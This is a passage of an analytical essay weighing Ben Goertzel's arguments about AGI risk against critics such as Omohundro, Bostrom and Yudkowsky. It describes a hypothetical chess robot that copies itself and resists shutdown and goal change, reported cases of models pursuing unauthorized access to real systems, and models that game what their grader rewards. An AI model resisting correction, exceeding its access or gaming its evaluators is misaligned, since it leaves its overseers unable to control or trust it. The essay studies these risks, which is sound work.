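Goertzel gave a much better answer in 2010, when Anna Salamon of SIAI used the random-mind argument in a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University. He said that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. Developers would give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it among people. This refutes the random-mind argument, because the proportion of friendly minds among all possible minds is a poor guide to what deliberate design would produce. But it doesn't show that deliberate design will succeed, since programmers also design their programs deliberately and still produce bugs. The risk depends a good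 deal on how much harm an AGI would do if its design fell slightly short of what its developers intended.

### What "fragile" means

Goertzel doubted that human value is particularly fragile. He thought it fairly robust because it has changed throughout history, already takes many forms, and will probably keep changing alongside AGI.

That answers the claim that an AGI with nearly human values would quickly lose them. But calling human values "fragile" mainly means that they are hard to specify. If a description of them leaves out one important part, a powerful system that follows the description exactly may produce something people would find worthless or horrible, even if the system's values never change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the example of an AI with the goal "make us smile", which paralyzes people's faces into permanent grins. That goal would be just as dangerous even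 if human culture were as robust as Goertzel believed.

Elsewhere in the essay Goertzel more or less granted the point. He called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and said that people understand it largely through experience and empathy. He concluded that an AGI should learn values by interacting with people. In 2015 he added that examples like the paralyzed smile are evidence against AIs with explicit utility functions (formulas that score every outcome) rather than against AI in general. This is a good reply to the smile example, because a system that had learned from people would know that nobody wanted paralysis, but it doesn't explain why the system would act on that knowledge.

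### How much warning before a takeoff?

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but declined to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and expected progress until then to be somewhat gradual. That would give researchers time to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. With a theory based on those experiments, humanity could decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AI Nanny" to watch over things.

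Even if AI reaches the human level gradually, it could advance quickly afterwards, and Goertzel expected that it would. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, he guessed that the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming Singularity would be much shorter than the 16 years Kurzweil allowed. So he disputed the takeoff premise less than the 2010 essay suggests, though he did expect a warning period before takeoff.

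The warning helps only if people can learn enough from weak systems to predict strong ones and are willing to stop if the results are bad. Goertzel himself undermined the second condition near the end of the 2010 essay, where he wrote that humanity is not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. That makes it hard to see how a pause could be one of the options.

### Omohundro's chess robot

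Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how likely the takeoff of an unproven AGI was to end badly. He expected the answer to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify by experimenting with early AGIs.

The best argument for pessimism had come from Goertzel's own conference. Steve Omohundro spoke at AGI-08 in Memphis, and Goertzel co-edited the proceedings that contain his paper. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The transcript of the talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess.

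Suppose the robot plans well and understands its situation. If its owner switches it off, it wins no more games. As an invented example, say it could win 10,000 games in its lifetime but faces a 50% chance of immediate shutdown, so it can expect 5,000 wins. If it gave up 100 of those games to copy itself onto other machines, and this cut the risk to 10%, its expected wins would rise to 0.9 × 9,900 = 8,910. Its goal gives it no reason not to do this. The robot has similar reasons to acquire more computing power and to stop anyone from changing its goal, since a future version that preferred checkers would win fewer games of chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues more generally that most goals require resources, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will usually want more of them.

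Goertzel's reply about random minds does not address Omohundro's argument, which also applies to carefully designed AGIs. If such an AGI's goal differed slightly from the one its designers wanted, it would have the same reasons to resist correction as a random mind.

Goertzel objected in 2012 that the argument relies on evolutionary ideas and works only if distinct AIs compete for resources. That is a misreading, because the chess robot example doesn't depend on rivals. Omohundro described economic and biological competition as pressures toward rational behavior, but he added that a self-improving AI would look for its own weaknesses without waiting for a competitor to exploit them.

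Goertzel made a better objection in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Self-protection may be useful for a "wide range" of goals, he said, but it doesn't follow that the AGIs people actually build will adopt it. Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems make plans instead of following fixed rules, so they will discover useful subgoals and find ways around any rule that forbids them. His answer assumes that the system pursues its goals single-mindedly. Goertzel suspected that real minds can't do this, because working from explicit goals takes too much computation, and that much of their behavior comes from other processes.

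Goertzel's uncertainty was reasonable, since nobody in 2012 could say how closely a real AGI would resemble the chess robot, but uncertainty is a weak argument for going ahead. Someone with no strong sense of whether a takeoff would kill everyone can fairly deny that it is "highly likely" to, but hasn't shown that it is unlikely. Near the end of the debate, Goertzel said something similar about both sides. He thought SIAI's arguments supported only "might plausibly kill everyone", that he could fully defend only the claim that a properly raised OpenCog might turn out benevolent, and that the rest was intuition. He also observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria. That is true of modern societies, but it works better as an explanation of why AGI projects go ahead than as an argument that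 they should.

### If nobody can prove an AGI safe

SIAI wanted a safe design before anyone built an advanced AGI. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a design safe. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists may revise. It also requires a precise goal, and nobody knows how to turn everyday ideas of safety or friendliness into one. Even without these problems, he expected any AGI that runs on affordable hardware to be partly unpredictable. His own GOLEM design might have kept its original goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

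These are good reasons to expect no proof, but they don't count against the Scary Idea, which is the conditional claim that without a proof, or something close to one, AGI will very probably end the human race. Anyone who believes that and then learns that no proof is possible should conclude that nobody ought to build AGI. Goertzel's argument about proofs therefore strengthens the case against building AGI, unless he has shown on other grounds that an unproven AGI would be reasonably safe.

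It does count against SIAI's practical plan, which was to avoid AGI development until theorists had solved the problem. It is also a reason to look for assurances that fall short of proof, such as extensive testing and limits on what a system can do. People fly in aircraft on roughly that basis, although an AGI, unlike an aircraft, might look for ways around its safety features.

### Orthogonality, and what Bostrom claimed

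The two sides remained on good terms. In December 2012 Goertzel and Bostrom organized a conference called AGI-Impacts at Oxford, where Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute. In his 2010 essay, Goertzel had named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. In his 2015 review of Bostrom's book, he called it a more rigorous and sober presentation of that idea than SIAI's own people had managed.

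Much of their disagreement concerned the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defined it as the claim that, in principle, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi, for example. Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals depend on each other in practice. He thought a mind with such a stupid goal would probably lose it on contact with the world. In 2015 he compared the possibility of such a mind to that of a person's head reassembling itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, which physics also allows but nobody worries about.

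Bostrom had already dealt with part of this in a footnote. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It doesn't imply that every goal is equally easy to give a machine, least of all a goal that respects humans. It is meant to block the inference that an AGI will be good because it is clever. To restore that inference, Goertzel would have to show that intelligence pushes goals in a direction that is good for people. A reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue similarly argued that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims we can infer something about goals from intelligence. But Goertzel is right that orthogonality alone doesn't establish how probable disaster is.

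In his 2015 review, Goertzel also agreed with much of the argument. He tended to accept that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably abandon them if it were free to modify itself. He partly agreed that its new goals would have little in common with human values. He was mainly unconvinced by the last step, that this would quite likely end the human race. He suggested that such minds might go somewhere else and leave people alone, and that people can no more predict this than ants can predict what human settlers will do to their colonies. In 2010 he had been much more confident that values are robust.

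### The 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Goertzel repeated that AGIs will be "mind children" shaped by human values and uses, and gave new evidence that intelligence and values go together. He argued that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. He also cited the influence of training on how LLMs behave.

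The comparison between animals is weak evidence about machines. Mammals share an evolutionary history of raising young and living in groups, which could explain their warmth without reference to intelligence. Humans are also more intelligent than other mammals, yet they run slaughterhouses. The LLM evidence is more relevant, but it shows that developers can influence values, not that intelligence improves them. If values come from training, a highly intelligent system with bad training could have bad values.

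Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader replied under the essay that they make a narrower claim, about superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Goertzel also has a low opinion of those methods, and says his Hyperon team wants systems more capable of intentionally doing good. He uses the kind of system his opponents fear most as evidence that values are trainable, but he is not really defending it.

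### The premises in 2026

By late 2026, some of what Goertzel expected had happened. No obscure program had suddenly taken over the world. Capabilities had risen quickly, but over several years and through a series of models that researchers could examine, and training had shaped much of those models' behavior. But he had called a hard takeoff very unlikely only until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. Serious people already call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, so that reassurance may soon no longer apply.

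Later evidence gives mixed support to his proposal to study early systems and learn from them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking skills in what the prompts described as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the worst case to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

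These incidents partly resemble Omohundro's chess robot, since the models treated a boundary as an obstacle to a narrow goal. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment, and some of the models tried to stop. Anthropic's researchers also learned from the incidents, much as Goertzel would have hoped. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 acted harmfully about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%, and the researchers found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. Worryingly for Goertzel's plan, Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, so it is unclear how well their scores predict behavior outside a test.

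Another result bears on Goertzel's 2015 argument that the danger belongs to reward-maximizing designs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain coding style while its users or developers preferred the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy used the style than the second, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the models' preferences among other authorities changed comparatively little. In tests of honesty, the late version's behavior depended much more on what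 it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning. Goertzel can say that he warned against this kind of design, and that Hyperon avoids it. But his 2010 essay denied that AGI in general was very likely to be fatal, and the leading developers chose the kind of training he considers risky. The result also complicates his hope of judging an early AGI's ethics by studying it, because a model that behaves well to get a high grade can look the same as one with good values as long as it expects to be graded. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models.

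In 2010 Goertzel was glad that the Scary Idea was confined to "a rather small subset of the futurist community", and he counted its rejection by other well-informed futurists as a point against it. The AGI-09 survey had already shown that his own circle was divided. In November 2026 Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His warning is not quite the Scary Idea, because a takeover might not cause extinction and a high risk may fall short of near certainty. Still, Goertzel can no longer use the view's unpopularity as evidence against it, though Christiano's warning doesn't prove SIAI right.

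## Goertzel's own proposals for safe and widely shared AGI

Goertzel has spent more than twenty years suggesting ways to make AGI turn out well. His proposals include an upbringing for young AGIs, a method for combining human values, a self-modifying system with fixed goals, a temporary AI guardian for the planet, and an open network that no single group controls. Not all of them are compatible, and he has since rejected parts of some.

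### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel's values help to explain his impatience. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) offers a "practical philosophy for the posthuman age". *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), a chapter he had put online earlier, presents those three values as the essential ones. Growth means "the creation of new patterns, out of old ones", and a Cosmist pursues joy, growth and freedom for all beings, human or not. In *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel, 2010) he adds that everything has some form of awareness, and that the universe as a whole quite likely does too.

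Hugo de Garis, an AGI researcher and friend of Goertzel's, uses "Cosmist" for people who would accept humanity's disappearance if better minds replaced it. Goertzel wants people to be able to choose whether to remain ordinary humans. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he hoped to make several copies of himself, some of which would merge with powerful AIs while others stayed much as he was.

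By these values, delaying AGI is a loss, because each year without it is a year without the new minds and experiences it might bring, and more people die of diseases it might cure. But the same values can also support caution. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that if the future is long enough, a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a very long wait. If growth could continue for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose about one part in 100 million of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save one part in 100, a million times as much. Goertzel can reply that waiting may not make AGI any safer, but that is a factual claim he can't establish from Cosmist values.

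People who don't share these values would bear the risk too, because refusing to merge with a machine wouldn't protect them from being killed by an AGI that somebody else built. If choice is an essential value, it is hard to see why they should have no say in whether anyone builds one.

### Raising an AGI

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, did not expect any guarantee that an advanced AGI would treat people well, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. One was to give the AGI a moral education. Its designers would build in several kinds of memory, because each supports a different part of ethics. For example, memories of past episodes would help it judge similar situations, and practised skills would become good habits. A teacher would then instruct it through example, conversation and feedback suited to its stage of development, so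 a young AGI would learn to share with its peers before anyone tried to explain justice to it.

They planned to start in a game world, with human players teaching characters controlled by OpenCog. The characters would also watch how their teachers treated others. Researchers would study the results before going further, as Goertzel had urged in 2010.

An AGI might learn the wrong lesson from this teaching, because Goertzel and Pitt wanted OpenCog to begin with a bias toward seeking its teacher's approval. Its good behavior in lessons might then show only that it was seeking approval. Similarly, the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied increasingly followed what they believed their grader wanted.

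Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that a human upbringing would work on a mind without a human body. Much of human empathy begins with an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a game character never has. They therefore recommended departing from human psychology and giving the AGI explicit, fairly stable top-level goals, from which it would derive its other goals. That is sensible, but somebody then has to choose the right goals and keep them stable, which teaching alone does not do.

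The plan also needs time. Goertzel and Pitt argued for building AGI "sooner not later" because turning the same ideas into a working AGI would take longer on the computers of 2012 than on later ones, which would let ethical theory keep pace. By 2026 that opportunity had mostly gone. OpenCog had not produced an AGI on slow machines, and the leading developers had the kind of computing power that Goertzel and Pitt had hoped to build AGI without.

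### Whose values?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AGI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes that converged. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) started from what people want now.

Goertzel explained the difference with one of Yudkowsky's examples. Fred decides to murder Steve. He says Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A wiser Fred would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie, but an AI works out that a wiser Fred wouldn't, and arranges the world accordingly. Most people would resent being overruled like this, and Goertzel thought finding such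 things out for oneself was an important part of being human.

Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) treats each person's goals and beliefs as a set. A computer then searches for a single set that is logically consistent, compact, close on average to the sets people hold, and supported by evidence. If Fred wants to kill Steve, that goal would probably be left out because few people want anything like it.

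The type of average used in CAV affects how badly the result can suit a minority. For example, one candidate set of values, A, might be at distances of 1, 1 and 7 from three people's own views, while another, B, is at a distance of 4 from all three. The ordinary average distance is 3 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. If the computer squares the distances before averaging them, A gets 17 and B gets 16, so B wins. Goertzel listed the type of average among many free parameters and called them "a feature not a bug", since different groups could use CAV to produce different sets of human-friendly goals. But groups that disagree about values would then have good reason to disagree about the parameters.

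Goertzel admitted that CAV was not provably beneficial and would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's method. In a society where most people approved of slavery, for example, CAV would treat slavery's closeness to their views as a point in its favor. Yudkowsky's extrapolation is meant to correct such mistakes. But when Goertzel used PLN to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time, the result was sometimes far from the original beliefs, even when a consistent set lay close to them. He thought that idealizing people's wishes might go astray in a similar way.

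By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt preferred to speak of "blended" volition, which people would work out together instead of leaving it to an optimization program. Their model was a method in which people with opposing views explore possible futures in detail. It had helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. The method gives people a more active part than CAV does, but nobody has used it with billions of people, and it would be far too slow if a hard takeoff had already begun.

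### GOLEM and the nagging parent

Goertzel designed GOLEM, the goal-oriented learning meta-architecture, to keep an AGI from dropping good goals while rewriting itself. An early version appears in *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* (Goertzel, 2010). A Chinese friend had told him that a self-modifying AGI needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals.

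The parent in the design is a fixed goal evaluator, which stands apart from the rest of the system and scores possible futures. The system changes itself as follows:

1. A searcher looks for new programs that could control the system.
2. A predictor estimates how likely each program is to lead to various futures.
3. The goal evaluator scores those futures.
4. A fixed "metaprogram" installs the program with the highest expected score.

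Suppose the current program has an expected score of 6. A new one has an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 10 and a 20% chance of leading to a future worth 0. Its expected score is 8, so the system adopts it. If the bad future were a disaster worth −20, the expected score would be 4 and the system would keep the old program.

The system can also replace its searcher and predictor, which is how it could become much more intelligent. A hard-wired tester scores each new predictor by how well it would have predicted the system's recorded past. The system's goal includes keeping the fixed parts. Goertzel thought someone could probably prove that such a system would keep its goals, provided that the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware, and he completed part of a proof.

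The tester may not work on a much cleverer program, which could create situations unlike anything in the records. Even a predictor with an excellent history might then fail when it mattered. Searching through huge numbers of programs makes this worse, because the program chosen may be one whose results the predictor badly overestimates. Goertzel thought the evaluator was the hardest part. It has to update the goals as the world changes while preserving their "spirit". Another AGI could do that, but it would also need something to oversee it.

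In 2010 Goertzel described the general approach as "not extraordinarily impractical", but he judged that GOLEM itself needed an infeasible amount of computing power. He later came to doubt fixed parts as well. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), he expects immutable components, guardrails and guardian AIs all to fail at the human level or beyond, because an AGI's adaptable parts would find ways around the fixed ones, or the AGI might persuade or bribe someone to change them.

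Goertzel now suggests metagoals, which are goals about how an AGI's other goals may change. One version relies on the contraction mapping theorem. As a simplified example, suppose every revision shrinks the distance between any two possible sets of goals to at most 90% of what it was. If the first revision moves the AGI's goals by one unit, the second can move them by at most 0.9, the third by at most 0.81, and so on. The total change can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 units, and the goals settle down.

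The theorem also implies that, if the condition holds for all possible goals, an AGI would end up with the same final goals whatever goals people originally gave it. Those final goals would depend entirely on how the AGI revised its goals. Goertzel offers only a rough mathematical sketch, and he expects metagoals to bias an AGI's development without absolutely guaranteeing the outcome.

### An AI Nanny for 200 years

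The AI Nanny resembles what Goertzel had called a "Singularity Steward" in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004). As he described it in 2011, it would be an AGI perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would also help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admitted was arbitrary.

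Goertzel argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that its advance lets people do more damage with less intelligence and money, and that human institutions are increasingly unable to keep watch. He thought a permanent ban undesirable. A Nanny would give people more time, and he expected it to be much easier to build than an AGI that stayed friendly while improving itself without limit. He called the Nanny "odious", but thought that governments were odious too and still necessary. His journal article on the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

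Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe AGI, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Nanny AI*. This seems largely right, because somebody would have to specify the Nanny's goals, make sure it understood them as intended, and correct it if it didn't. Goertzel proposed programming it to be open-minded about having misread its goals, though he conceded that it might misread that instruction too. He replied "Oops" to the suggestion that people might discover a fatal flaw just after switching it on.

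An AI Nanny doesn't have to solve the hard problem of keeping its goals through radical self-improvement. But it depends on inhibitions that its programmers build in, and in 2024 Goertzel no longer expected guardrails to hold.

The Nanny would also concentrate extraordinary power. Its builders might include a secret command that made it obey only them. Goertzel thought they would have good reason not to, because rivals might torture them for the password. He suggested an open, international and democratic project, which could give many people a say in the design. But once the Nanny was running, it would have to stop anyone from building a rival, so it fits badly with his later call for decentralized AGI. An open project would also give rivals the means to build their own AGI. Goertzel and Pitt imagined one team building a Nanny while another rushed toward the Singularity, each with its own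 copy of the same code.

### Is open AGI safer?

Goertzel argues for open, decentralized AGI mainly because he thinks that concentrated control is the greater danger, that having many contributors weakens the influence of narrow goals, and that openness exposes faults.

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel warned that fear of AGI could drive its development underground or lead to regulation that gives a small elite control. He considered these outcomes much more dangerous than a broad public building AGI in the open. Goertzel and Pitt had already argued in 2012 that secrecy gives poor protection, because someone can take over a closed group's leadership, outsiders can use force against it, or a member can defect for money or power, as has often happened in history.

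Open development has its own danger. In his 2010 essay Goertzel worried about malicious people using early AGI, and publishing the code would help them get it. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists might copy an open project. They took some comfort in how little use terrorists make of dangerous public knowledge, apparently because they rarely have the skill to turn it into working technology. But an AGI could supply that skill. In his argument for the Nanny, published five months earlier, Goertzel had assumed that technology was making skill less of an obstacle. Goertzel and Pitt said that they couldn't weigh the two dangers rigorously and that their preference for openness was intuitive.

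Goertzel and Pitt claimed that an AGI is far less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of different people help to develop and govern it. That may be true of the main version, but anyone can copy an open system and give the copy other goals. They compared a distributed AGI to Bitcoin and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, which keep working well as long as most participants follow the rules. A few dishonest Bitcoin users can't easily rewrite the payment record because the rest of the network won't accept their version, but a few people could run a dangerous AGI without anyone else's acceptance. Goertzel and Pitt also hoped that a community of AGIs would restrain a member that went wrong, but they admitted that this would be no protection if that member underwent a hard takeoff.

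They cited a saying from open-source software, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," to argue that openness exposes faults. This works best when people can understand what they are looking at. A programmer can read a rule written in MeTTa but can learn much less from the billions of numbers in a neural network, although publishing them lets outsiders run more tests. The saying is therefore a better argument for an open Hyperon than for an open LLM. Attackers can look for faults too, and when someone finds a dangerous one after release, the developers can publish a correction but can't make everyone delete the old copies.

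In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods and goals was probably good, but that sharing source code and scientific results could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but one with a month's lead can't. This is a serious problem for Goertzel, who also wants AGI to advance slowly enough for ethics to keep up.

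### Who decides at SingularityNET

SingularityNET is Goertzel's practical attempt at decentralization. It raised about $36 million in December 2017 by selling a digital token, reportedly in about a minute. Developers can list AI services on its marketplace, and customers pay for them with tokens. A blockchain keeps the register of services and handles payments, while the AI programs run on ordinary computers. The marketplace could let small developers find customers without going through a large technology company, but it doesn't give customers a say in how anyone builds AGI.

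In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other token projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to merge their tokens. The computing network CUDOS joined later that year. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, which reduced the alliance to SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS.

Token holders have voted on some large decisions, including the merger. But people with more tokens have more influence, and most people own none, so these votes are a poor substitute for the democratic control that Goertzel describes. Goertzel leads both the Hyperon research and the foundation that pays for much of it. That is a normal way to run a research project, but a small group still mainly controls the design of Hyperon's goals.

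Goertzel has also tried to widen the discussion through a series of summits on Beneficial General Intelligence, which he started in Panama City in 2024. He described the 2025 summit in Istanbul as a chance for people from around the world to think about how to nudge AGI in good directions. The summits can spread ideas, but they have no authority over the companies building the most capable systems.

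### The 2026 call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the leading developers to slow down improvements to their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The White House objected, and Beijing called it fearmongering.

Goertzel responded two days later with *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). He agreed that AI was being developed without enough care and that the risks were real, but he thought sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He explained this by arguing that evolution gave humans both selfish and cooperative motives, and that civilization makes these harder to reconcile, so people tell themselves flattering stories about why they act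 as they do.

Goertzel argues that a mind needs both to preserve its identity and to grow beyond it. In his theory, evil is an imbalance between these two drives, and it can develop in any person, company or country. Competition for scarce resources often causes this imbalance. He therefore rejects the idea that safety depends mainly on getting AGI into the right hands, and he admits that grandiosity has affected him too.

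This is a fair reason to be suspicious when a few companies propose rules for their own industry. It is little help in judging whether slowing down would reduce the risk, since people with mixed motives can still give good advice. Goertzel also has a rival project, and his theory gives no reason to trust his motives more than Amodei's.

Goertzel and Pitt predicted in 2012 that after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made human-level AGI look close, some countries would press on even if others wanted a ban. They also thought a widely violated ban could be worse than none, because it would move development to places that cared less about ethics. The first responses from Washington and Beijing fit the prediction. But those responses came within days, and Amodei was asking companies to slow down, which is easier to arrange than the worldwide ban Goertzel and Pitt had in mind.
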